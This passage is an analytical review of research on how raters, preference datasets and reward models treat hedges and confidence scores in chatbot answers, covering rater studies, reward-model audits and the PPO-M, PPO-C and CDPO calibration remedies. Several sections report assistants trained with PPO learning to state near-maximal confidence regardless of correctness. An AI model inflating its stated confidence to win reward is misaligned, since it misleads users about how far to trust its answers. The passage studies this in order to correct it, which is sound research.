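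In a larger experiment on more ordinary questions, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 people a correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, confident or unconfident language, information about sources, or nothing extra. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

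This agrees with the experiments on human advisers, but crowdworkers' ratings record their initial impressions. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, and said she therefore wouldn't need to check it herself.

Hedges can have a large effect when they mark the statements that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers knew which of an AI partner's statements were wrong and hedged only those. Participants rated these statements 17 points less likely to be correct and accepted 34% of them instead of 59%. Acceptance of the correct statements, which had no hedges, barely changed (74% against 79%).

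Real systems can't identify exactly which of their statements are wrong. When the AI partner hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged on 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct statements also fell, by 18.4 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Given the size of these drops, the lack of significance is probably due more to the small amount of data than to the absence of an effect.

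In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that detailed responses with a medium level of confidence changed people's beliefs most. The 304 participants estimated the probability that a factual claim was true, read an AI response, and then estimated it again. They also did a similar task with opinions. Each participant saw responses at three levels of confidence, with either little or much supporting detail. Highly confident responses also moved people's estimates, but were less likely to make them change sides. An emphatic tone may put off raters who already doubt an answer, though this study doesn't isolate that reason.

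Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, come closest to finding no effect of tone. They asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Tone had little influence on people's opinions of the advice, but accuracy had a large one. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about 2 points less on a 7-point scale. Between 62% and 87% of them called each accurate piece accurate, while 11% to 36% called each inaccurate piece accurate.

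But participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answers were meant to be tentative. If the tentative texts didn't sound tentative, the study can't show what happens when people notice a difference. Denecke and Gabarron, who describe the work as exploratory, also didn't match the texts, randomise their order or have a clinician check which advice was right. The study's most useful lesson may be that a few cautious phrases don't necessarily make a whole answer less assertive.

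### Whether trained raters do better

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, and there is some evidence that this would improve accuracy in general. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then edited them where needed. One flawed answer recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. They had 377 crowdworkers compare answers in pairs, and 20 experts judge a sample of 200 pairs.

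They summarised the choices with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a difference of d points gives the higher-rated side an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a tie as half a win:

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

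These ratings give a correct answer an expected score of 59% with crowdworkers and 83% with experts against a seriously wrong answer of the same length. If the correct answer is only half as long as the wrong one, these fall to 42% and 69%. Crowdworkers therefore leaned towards the longer answer even when it contained major errors.

The experts had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no particular expertise in the topics, so their advantage probably came from reading more carefully. Their ratings are less precise because they judged so few pairs. Asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language did not significantly improve their judgments, which suggests that asking raters better questions can't fully make up for a lack of careful checking.

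Newer work also finds crowd ratings unreliable, including for qualities other than factual accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers overrated the empathy of messages compared with experts, and median agreement between the two groups was only 0.33 out of a perfect 1. Screening may not solve this. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 human annotations and judged 45.3% of them correct, and they noted that quality varied even among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task.

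None of these comparisons between experts and crowdworkers varied the tone of the texts. The closest evidence is still from Hosking and colleagues, who checked texts themselves and found no fewer errors in assertive ones than in cautious ones. But they had a strong reason to look past the tone, because they had written the instructions that produced it.

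## Hedging in preference data and an early reward model

Developers store raters' choices as preference pairs. Several of these datasets are public, so anyone can count how often the hedged answer in a pair lost. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2024 as the last step in explaining why chatbots sounded so confident. Before looking for a cause in the training data, they measured how often models used strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and weakeners (expressions of uncertainty), and how much people relied on answers containing each.

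### How the models of 2023 used markers

The researchers tested nine models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude Instant from Anthropic. Each model answered 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, under 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 answers. One prompt contained only the question. The other 48 also asked the model to explain its thinking step by step, express how certain it was, or both.

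When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers had a marker of any kind. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the models to express certainty raised it to 65%. The 5% may understate how often these models hedged in ordinary conversation, because a multiple-choice question can be answered with just a letter.

Across the 48 longer prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Claude 2 used the two more evenly, while Claude Instant and the smallest LLaMA-2 model tended to use more weakeners. Many other answers contained an expression in between, such as "I'm fairly confident", which the researchers counted separately.

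Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The markers therefore carried some information about correctness, but the strengtheners greatly overstated it, since 47% of the answers that expressed certainty or confidence were wrong.

None of the nine is a current model, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

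### A trivia game with misleading hints

Zhou and colleagues studied how people use such markers by adapting a game from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. They paid people in the United States to play a quiz with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Every question asked for the capital of a country, and the researchers picked the hardest ones from a trivia site so that players would have little besides Marvin's wording to guide them. For each question, a player could either rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

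In the control version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply. They never saw an answer and earned no points. These are some of the openings and the share of people who relied on them:

| Marvin's opening | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
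| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. The averages are clearer, with people relying on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and about 10% of weakeners.

The figure for plain statements matters most because it suggests that people took the absence of a marker to mean that Marvin was sure. If that holds for real assistants, a model can sound certain just by no longer hedging, without learning to write "I'm 100% certain". The result calls for some caution, because a player who sees 106 unfinished replies in a row, differing mostly in how they express certainty, will soon work out what the researchers are interested in.

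Three more groups of 25 played a fuller version with 50 questions. They saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each decision whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero.

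For one group, Marvin was calibrated: it used strengtheners on right answers and weakeners on wrong ones. For the overconfident version, the researchers put strengtheners on five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. For the underconfident version, they put weakeners on five right answers among the first 20. In both cases, the last 30 questions were calibrated. The share of good decisions came out as follows:

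| Marvin | First 20 questions | Last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

Players with the calibrated Marvin made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole game. After about 20 questions, they relied on 99% of strengthened answers and about 1% of hedged ones.

Zhou and colleagues describe players of the overconfident version as over-reliant, because in the first 20 questions they relied on 81% of strengthened answers when only 66% of these were right. This seems a little unfair, since under the scoring rules relying on an answer gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. An answer with a two-thirds chance of being right gains an average of a third of a point. If 10 of the 20 answers were right, a player who relied on every strengthened answer and looked up every hedged one would have made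 15 good decisions, or 75%, which is about what the players achieved.

The stronger evidence of harm comes from the last 30 questions, where anyone who followed the markers would have made no mistakes. Players who had seen confident errors still made about four bad decisions there, while players who had seen needless hedges made fewer than one. Witnesses in mock trials also lost credibility when they were confidently wrong, and in this study the loss continued after the agent had become reliable. The researchers also report that early overconfidence led players to rely on hedged answers more often (9% against 3%). They attribute the 3% to the control version, but the paper elsewhere puts that version's average at about 10%. The 3% may come from the calibrated version instead, so this finding is less secure.

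"Lasting" harm here means harm over 30 further questions in one sitting. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which could have removed some of the players Marvin's wording had confused most.

### Where the confidence came from

Zhou and colleagues next compared models at different stages of training. From the GPT-3 family, they used davinci, a base model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text; text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003 used more strengtheners. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but Meta had trained the chat models with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The preference for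 strengtheners remained even at the maximum temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words most random.

This points to RLHF but not to any particular part of it. The researchers therefore examined a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, which had built it on a language model called DeBERTa. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with a reply that consisted only of an opening, such as "I think it's". They scored 183 of these question-and-reply pairs, using 30 common openings:

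| Type of opening | Average reward | People who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

Only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Weakeners scored lowest, as one would expect if raters disliked hedging. But strengtheners scored about 3.2 points below plain openings, a bigger gap than the 2.7 points between strengtheners and weakeners. People trusted "I'm certain it's" as much as a plain opening, while the reward model scored it much lower. Trust differs from quality, since someone can believe a person who says they are 100% certain of a capital city and still find that an odd way to answer.

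Finally, they searched four datasets used to train this reward model for strengtheners and weakeners. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing answers from WebGPT (a model that could search the web) and the other comparing summaries. The other two were Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset (HH-RLHF) and "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise".

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
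| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues found slightly more strengtheners among the rejected texts than among the chosen ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

These figures clearly show that raters did not favor emphasis, and that they slightly disliked hedging. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, the table implies that texts with a weakener won about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48%. In direct comparisons, plain texts beat both hedged and strengthened texts by 9%. The raters' choices separated the two kinds of marker only when a hedged text was paired with a strengthened one, in which case they chose the hedged text 8% less often.

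Plain statements score best, but RLHF models still use many strengtheners such as "I'm certain", probably because most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. A model that has to include a marker scores higher with a strengthener, which has the smaller penalty. When the prompt contained only the question, the models nearly always gave a plain answer, as expected from the reward scores. This explanation assumes that OpenAI's and Meta's own reward models had similar preferences to OpenAssistant's, which could not be tested here.

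### Whether raters disliked the hedges themselves

The researchers counted markers without accounting for accuracy. In their tests, hedged answers were right much less often than strengthened ones, so raters who cared only about accuracy would have marked the hedged answers down.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that strengthened answers are right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, as in the MMLU tests. Suppose also that raters ignore markers completely. When only one of two answers is right they pick it 70% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. The strengthened answer is the only right one in 36% of pairs, and the hedged answer is the only right one in 15%. The strengthened answer then wins

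0.36 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.5 ≈ 54%

of comparisons and the hedged answer 46%. This is a gap of 8 points, about the size of the one in the preference data, from raters with no feelings about hedging at all.

The accuracy figures come from exam questions and the preference data from summaries and conversations, so the match is partly coincidence. Accuracy also doesn't easily explain why plain texts beat strengthened ones. Strengtheners appeared in 17% of all wrong answers in the MMLU tests, which implies that the models were right about 45% of the time overall, less often than when they used a strengthener. Raters who looked only at accuracy should therefore have favoured strengthened texts. A mild dislike of markers in general seems plausible, but the data can't show how much of the penalty on hedges is due to it.

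The count also has smaller problems. The researchers built their list of markers from answers to exam questions, then searched for the same phrases in quite different texts. In a summary of someone's personal story, "I'm not sure" may describe the doubts of the person in the story. The researchers also describe all four datasets as human-annotated, but the name "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise" suggests that people may not have made all of the choices in that dataset.

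The reward-model test avoids the problem of accuracy because its replies contain no answer that could be right or wrong. Leaving out the answer is also the test's main weakness, because it produces unfinished sentences such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and hardly any reply in the training data would have looked like that. A reward model might score this fragment low because hedged openings usually come before worse answers, but it might score the full sentence "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" quite differently.

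The size of the scores is another reason for doubt. If plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons with hedged ones, a 9-point lead, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(54.5/45.5), or about 0.18. The gap on unfinished replies was 5.9, more than 30 times as large. Taken literally, a gap of 5.9 means that raters would choose the plain version 997 times in 1,000. Other differences between real pairs dilute the effect of a hedge, but probably not by that much. The order of the three scores may well be right, but their size probably reflects how this reward model handled strange inputs more than how strongly raters preferred plain text.

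Neither test contains a matched pair of complete answers, with right and wrong versions of each. Later researchers have tested newer reward models on such pairs, and those results are much better evidence on whether a hedge by itself lowers the score.

Zhou and colleagues mention swapping the labels on some preference pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that it could introduce new biases. If hedged texts often lost because they were worse, swapping would teach the reward model to prefer worse answers. Adding pairs that differ only in the hedge would be safer.

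### What later datasets reward

Searching for a fixed list of phrases misses anything not on the list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used the data to identify which differences to examine in seven preference datasets.

They first turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into simpler components, then describes each difference with about 4 features out of a possible 32. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, and a smaller model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices:

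P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The last term is an improvement on the earlier count, because raters often favour longer responses and hedging can go along with a change in length. Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means, roughly, that a response with the feature wins 43% of the time, while a response whose rival has the feature wins 57%. These are the features closest to hedging or certainty:

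| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 |
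| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Most of this looks like a broader and stronger version of the earlier result. The effect is largest in LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and HH-RLHF shows a penalty on uncertainty in both audits.

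But several of the descriptions combine expressing uncertainty with failing to answer. A rater can mark down a response that expresses uncertainty *instead of answering* because it is unhelpful, without minding the uncertainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" does give an answer. The feature closest to pure wording is tentative language in PKU-SafeRLHF, which had a small effect in the opposite direction. That dataset contains many harmful requests, where a tentative reply may also be the safer one, so the 3-point effect is weak evidence about wording alone. The LMArena feature also covers disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing claims to other people. The strongest dislike in that dataset was of refusals, and some of the cautious responses may have been partial refusals. These figures are stronger evidence that raters dislike evasive responses than that they dislike hedged answers.

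The subject also matters. PRISM encouraged raters to bring up contentious topics such as abortion and religion, and replies that gave definitive opinions or expressed uncertainty both did worse there. Replies that declined to give a personal opinion on controversial topics also did worse, by 14 points. The raters seem to have wanted replies that were balanced but still informative.

Raters in Community Alignment sometimes explained their choices, and one comment shows how a qualified answer can win. The rater was comparing responses about the level of language skill needed for a job. They liked one that gave B1 or B2 for most positions and C1 for some senior roles, and complained that another was "too strict". Unlike a "maybe", the qualification specified when the answer would change.

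*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a similar method to compare people with three AI judges and found one exception to the general pattern. People tended to prefer responses that favoured flexibility or "embracing uncertainty" over responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while all three AI judges tended to prefer the latter. The difference probably reflects the kind of advice more than its wording, since a response can recommend embracing uncertainty in a confident tone.

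Raters also tended to reject responses in which a model talked about its own limits. In the Tulu 3 mixture, a collection of preference data for training open models, responses with statements about being an AI and about its capabilities or limitations had a 20-point lower win rate. In PRISM, responses that did not mention being an AI did 8 points better. The effect in LMArena was only 3 points, for responses that claimed to have no personal experiences or opinions. Much of this may be impatience with stock phrases, as responses that avoided the words "As an AI" did 5 points better in PRISM. These broad features don't separate stock phrases from useful admissions, such as an assistant saying it can't check today's exchange rate.

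Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers where they could identify them, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their audit therefore provides little evidence about questions such as what the capital of Mauritania is. The effects they report are also correlations, so a feature may be more common in losing responses without being the reason raters rejected them.

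The raters' reasons matter less for training, however, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts their choices and may then give helpful answers lower scores for hedging too. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, and cite Zhou and colleagues in support. That evidence is indirect. Zhou and colleagues counted markers in HH-RLHF and scored openings with a reward model trained partly on it, but they did not train an assistant on the dataset to test whether doing so made the assistant more overconfident.

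## Reward models and stated confidence scores

The OpenAssistant reward model gave low scores to hedged openings, but those openings were unfinished sentences. Leng and colleagues used complete answers and changed only the confidence score at the end, for example from "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2". Their paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, also examines whether preference training makes assistants state higher confidence scores and proposes ways to prevent it.

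### One answer, two scores

The answers came from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models with about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers added an instruction to each prompt, asking for an answer followed by a rating from 0 to 10 of how confident the assistant was that the answer was "accurate or helpful". They then appended random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. As a baseline, they compared the original answers without the instruction or scores.

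These are the results for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant whose word probabilities can serve as reward scores:

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no scores | Chosen wins 2,737 to 231 | Chosen wins 2,240 to 745 |
| Same chosen answer, high against low | High wins 2,884 to 89 | High wins 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Same rejected answer, high against low | High wins 2,598 to 374 | High wins 1,755 to 1,222 |
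| Chosen with low against rejected with high | Rejected wins 1,754 to 1,198 | Chosen wins 1,922 to 1,063 |

ArmoRM rated the rejected answer above the chosen one in 8% of pairs without confidence scores. This rose to 59% when the rejected answer ended with a high confidence score and the chosen one with a low score, though each score was only a few characters long.

Preferring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, so the clearest sign of bias is in the third row, where ArmoRM preferred the high score on 87% of rejected answers. Even this figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a rejected answer is only worse than the one it was compared with and may still be good. For example, one rejected answer explains how to detail a car by washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing it, and a confidence score of 8 seems reasonable for that.

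The researchers tested 15 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each preferred the high confidence score more than half the time, for both chosen and rejected answers. For rejected answers, the rate ranged from 55% for UltraRM-13B to 94% for two models from the OpenRLHF project.

The preference was usually much weaker without the added instruction. ArmoRM preferred the high score on only 53% of rejected answers, and giving the rejected answer the high score raised that answer's wins only from 231 to 322. StableLM 2 12B Chat preferred the low score. Much of the effect therefore depends on having the score explained in the prompt. The figures with the instruction are still the relevant ones for training, because an assistant asked for a score will have such an instruction in its prompt.

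The test has the same limitation as comparing strengthened answers with hedged ones. It included no version with a middling score, or with the instruction but no score, so we can't tell whether the reward models raised their ratings for a 9 or lowered them for a 2.

### Stated confidence before and after training

If reward models favour high confidence scores, an assistant trained on their rewards should learn to give high scores. Leng and colleagues first compared two public assistants with their earlier versions. Developers had trained one with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training against a reward model, and the other with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. On six sets of questions, the earlier versions' confidence scores varied fairly widely, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave scores near the top of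 the scale.

The researchers then trained assistants themselves, starting from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning. They used 20,480 prompts and ran PPO once with the original prompts and once with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows how Llama 3 did on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when it answered without showing any reasoning:

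| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% |
| PPO with score requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates average stated confidence by adding ECE to accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is its average confidence. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is an upper limit.

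Leng and colleagues say that standard PPO worsened calibration, but ECE rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons (two models, six datasets, and answers with and without reasoning) and fell in 13. ECE can fall when a model becomes more accurate, even if it also states higher confidence, so it helps to look at the sum of accuracy and ECE. That sum rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only about one point on average, partly because the starting models already stated very high confidence.

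PPO with score requests had a much larger effect on Llama 3. Once training rewarded the scores themselves, the model gave almost every answer a 10, and its AUC fell from 0.58 under standard PPO to 0.51. AUC is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half, so at 0.5 the scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

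Mistral changed much less. Its sum on the same test rose from 95.2% under standard PPO to 96.0% with score requests. The researchers penalized Mistral five times as strongly for drifting from its starting model, which would limit how far a biased reward could move it. They also used a lower learning rate and a different reward model, so the penalty may not be the main reason.

### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

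The first remedy, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before it trains an assistant. Each preference pair becomes four texts, the chosen and rejected answers with a high and a low score each. Writing R for the reward, the new loss is:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

A reward model that gives the same reward whatever the stated confidence score has a loss of 1.39. If it always rewards a high confidence score 2 points more than a low one, the loss is 2.25. If it favors the high score by 2 points on chosen answers and the low score by 2 points on rejected ones, the loss falls to 0.25. The loss doesn't compare chosen answers with rejected ones, so the researchers apply it to a reward model that can already do this.

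Leng and colleagues took roughly 2,500 pairs of answers from each of 12 public datasets as training data. Where a dataset rated both answers, they kept only pairs with a large gap in quality, because in some maths pairs with a small gap, both answers reached the same solution by different routes. Teaching the reward model that one of those answers deserved low confidence would be misleading. Four datasets had no such ratings, so they picked pairs at random, and some ambiguous pairs probably remained.

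This is how often the Llama 3 reward model made each choice before and after retraining:

| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a chosen answer | 97% | 64% |
| High score on a rejected answer | 94% | 38% |
| Chosen answer over rejected, no scores | 83% | 82% |

Retraining removed the blanket preference for high scores without making the reward model noticeably worse at picking the better answer. But the retrained model still preferred the wrong score on more than a third of answers of each kind. It no longer sees the rival answer, which makes it hard to judge whether an answer would have won or lost a comparison.

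### PPO-C: adjusting the reward

The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. When an assistant gives an answer with a confidence score, the training program removes the score and has the reward model rate the bare answer. It then adjusts this rating, r′, according to the confidence, s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

r = r′ + w × (r′ − average) × (s − 0.5)

The average is a running one. After each batch of answers, the program sets it to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch's mean rating. The constant w, which is 2 in the main experiments, controls the size of the adjustment. With an average of 0.5, the formula gives these rewards:

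| Rating of the bare answer | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

An assistant therefore earns more by stating high confidence on answers with above-average ratings and low confidence on the rest.

When w is 2, the formula simplifies to r = average + 2s × (r′ − average), so the confidence s works like the size of a bet. An answer with a confidence of 0 earns the average reward, and a confidence of 1 doubles the answer's distance from the average, whether it scored above or below.

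The bet interpretation also shows that PPO-C doesn't directly reward calibration. Suppose an assistant expects a 70% chance of a rating of 1 and a 30% chance of a rating of 0. If the average rating is 0.5, its expected reward is 0.78 for stating 0.7 and 0.90 for stating 1, so it should always exaggerate. PPO-M has a similar problem, because its training treats every score from 7 to 10 as equally high and includes no scores from 4 to 6. With both methods, calibration improves partly because training stops before the assistant reaches these extremes. A suitable reward based on verified correctness can make 0.7 the best score to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

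If w is above 2, worse answers can earn more than better ones at low confidence. With w at 4 and the same average, a terrible answer rated −3 would earn 4 at a confidence of 0, while a good answer rated 1 would earn at most 2. The PPO-C experiments used only values of 0.5, 1 and 2, which avoid the problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which rewards that combine accuracy and calibration can lead a model to answer wrongly so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

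The correction also depends on updating the running average. When Leng and colleagues kept the average fixed at its initial value, Llama 3's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, about the same as with PPO and score requests but no correction. This is probably because the ratings of the assistant's answers rise during training until nearly every answer scores above a fixed average, and high confidence is then always rewarded.

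### What the remedies changed

The table gives ECE, AUC and accuracy, in that order, for Llama 3 when it reasoned step by step. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The professional exams cover fields such as law and medicine.

| Test | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.257 / 0.523 / 73.9% | 0.191 / 0.550 / 77.0% | 0.155 / 0.558 / 76.4% |
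| SciQ | 0.086 / 0.676 / 87.9% | 0.039 / 0.664 / 87.7% | 0.018 / 0.647 / 86.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 / 0.629 / 73.6% | 0.156 / 0.579 / 73.5% | 0.117 / 0.605 / 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.473 / 0.585 / 41.1% | 0.428 / 0.567 / 43.7% | 0.329 / 0.519 / 46.8% |
| Object counting | 0.365 / 0.502 / 63.4% | 0.286 / 0.534 / 70.3% | 0.253 / 0.525 / 69.6% |
| Professional exams | 0.431 / 0.561 / 46.4% | 0.433 / 0.542 / 44.2% | 0.380 / 0.597 / 43.5% |

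Leng and colleagues highlight PPO-M's result on GSM8K, where ECE was 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than for PPO with score requests. That baseline had an ECE of 0.255 and an accuracy of 74.3%. Compared with standard PPO, ECE was 6.57 points lower and accuracy 3.11 points higher. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives an average stated confidence of about 99.8% for PPO with score requests and 96.1% for PPO-M. So more than 40% of the drop in ECE came from getting more problems right, and the rest from stating lower confidence.

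Across both models and both ways of answering, PPO-M had a lower ECE than standard PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had a lower ECE than standard PPO in all 24. The size of the reduction varied a lot. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.9.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that both methods consistently raise AUC. PPO-M had a higher AUC than standard PPO in 13 of the 24 comparisons and PPO-C did in 16, but few of the AUCs were high enough to be useful. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C lowered Llama 3's confidence scores and reduced its ECE by almost a third, but its AUC fell to 0.52, which means the scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

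The researchers also checked whether the assistants remained useful for other tasks. MT-Bench has 80 conversations with follow-up questions, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. A higher score is better on both:

| Training | Llama 3, MT-Bench / Arena-Hard | Mistral, MT-Bench / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.34 / 10.0 | 7.65 / 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 / 14.6 | 7.84 / 10.5 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 / 14.1 | 7.95 / 9.9 |
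| PPO-C | 7.87 / 13.7 | 7.92 / 11.4 |

Both remedies kept most of PPO's gains, although PPO-C lowered Llama 3's Arena-Hard score by nearly a point. Raising PPO-C's w from 0.5 to 2 cut Llama 3's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046 when the model answered without reasoning, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87 and its Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7.

Leng and colleagues also tried the remedies together. On the same CommonsenseQA test, the combination had an ECE of 0.177, slightly worse than standard PPO and much worse than PPO-C alone.

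### The DPO version

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss and called the result calibrated DPO, or CDPO. The reward r is now β times the logarithm of an answer's probability under the assistant, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − w × [log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) + log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))]

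Both terms in r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) contain the same answer, so its probability cancels out and only the probabilities of the two scores remain. CDPO therefore directly teaches the assistant which score to write after a given answer, while the PPO methods reward a suitable score only when the assistant happens to produce one.

This may be why CDPO has the best results in the paper for telling right answers from wrong ones. It had a higher AUC than the DPO model it started from in all 24 comparisons, and a lower ECE in 23. For Mistral with step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Mistral's Arena-Hard score also rose, from 13.4 to 15.9. Llama 3's performance suffered more, with its accuracy under step-by-step reasoning falling 4.9 points on GSM8K and 8.1 on object counting. Leng and colleagues acknowledge some loss of performance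 and say the method still needs tuning for DPO.

One of their control experiments suggests that preference training does not always inflate stated confidence. They continued ordinary DPO training on the same pairs without any confidence scores. Mistral's ECE on CommonsenseQA without reasoning fell from 0.177 to 0.116, while its accuracy rose by less than a point, which implies that its average stated confidence fell by about 5 points. The sum of accuracy and ECE also fell on the other five tests, which suggests that stated confidence fell there too. With Llama 3, the extra training made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA. The effect of preference training on stated confidence seems to depend on the pairs and the starting model. Part of CDPO's advantage for Mistral also came from the additional data.

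### When the reward model prefers a wrong answer

None of these methods checks whether an answer is correct. PPO-M and CDPO treat chosen answers as deserving confidence, and PPO-C does the same for answers with above-average ratings. So developers need no answer key and can train on open-ended requests, such as writing a spreadsheet formula. But the methods can also reward confidence in errors that a reward model fails to detect.

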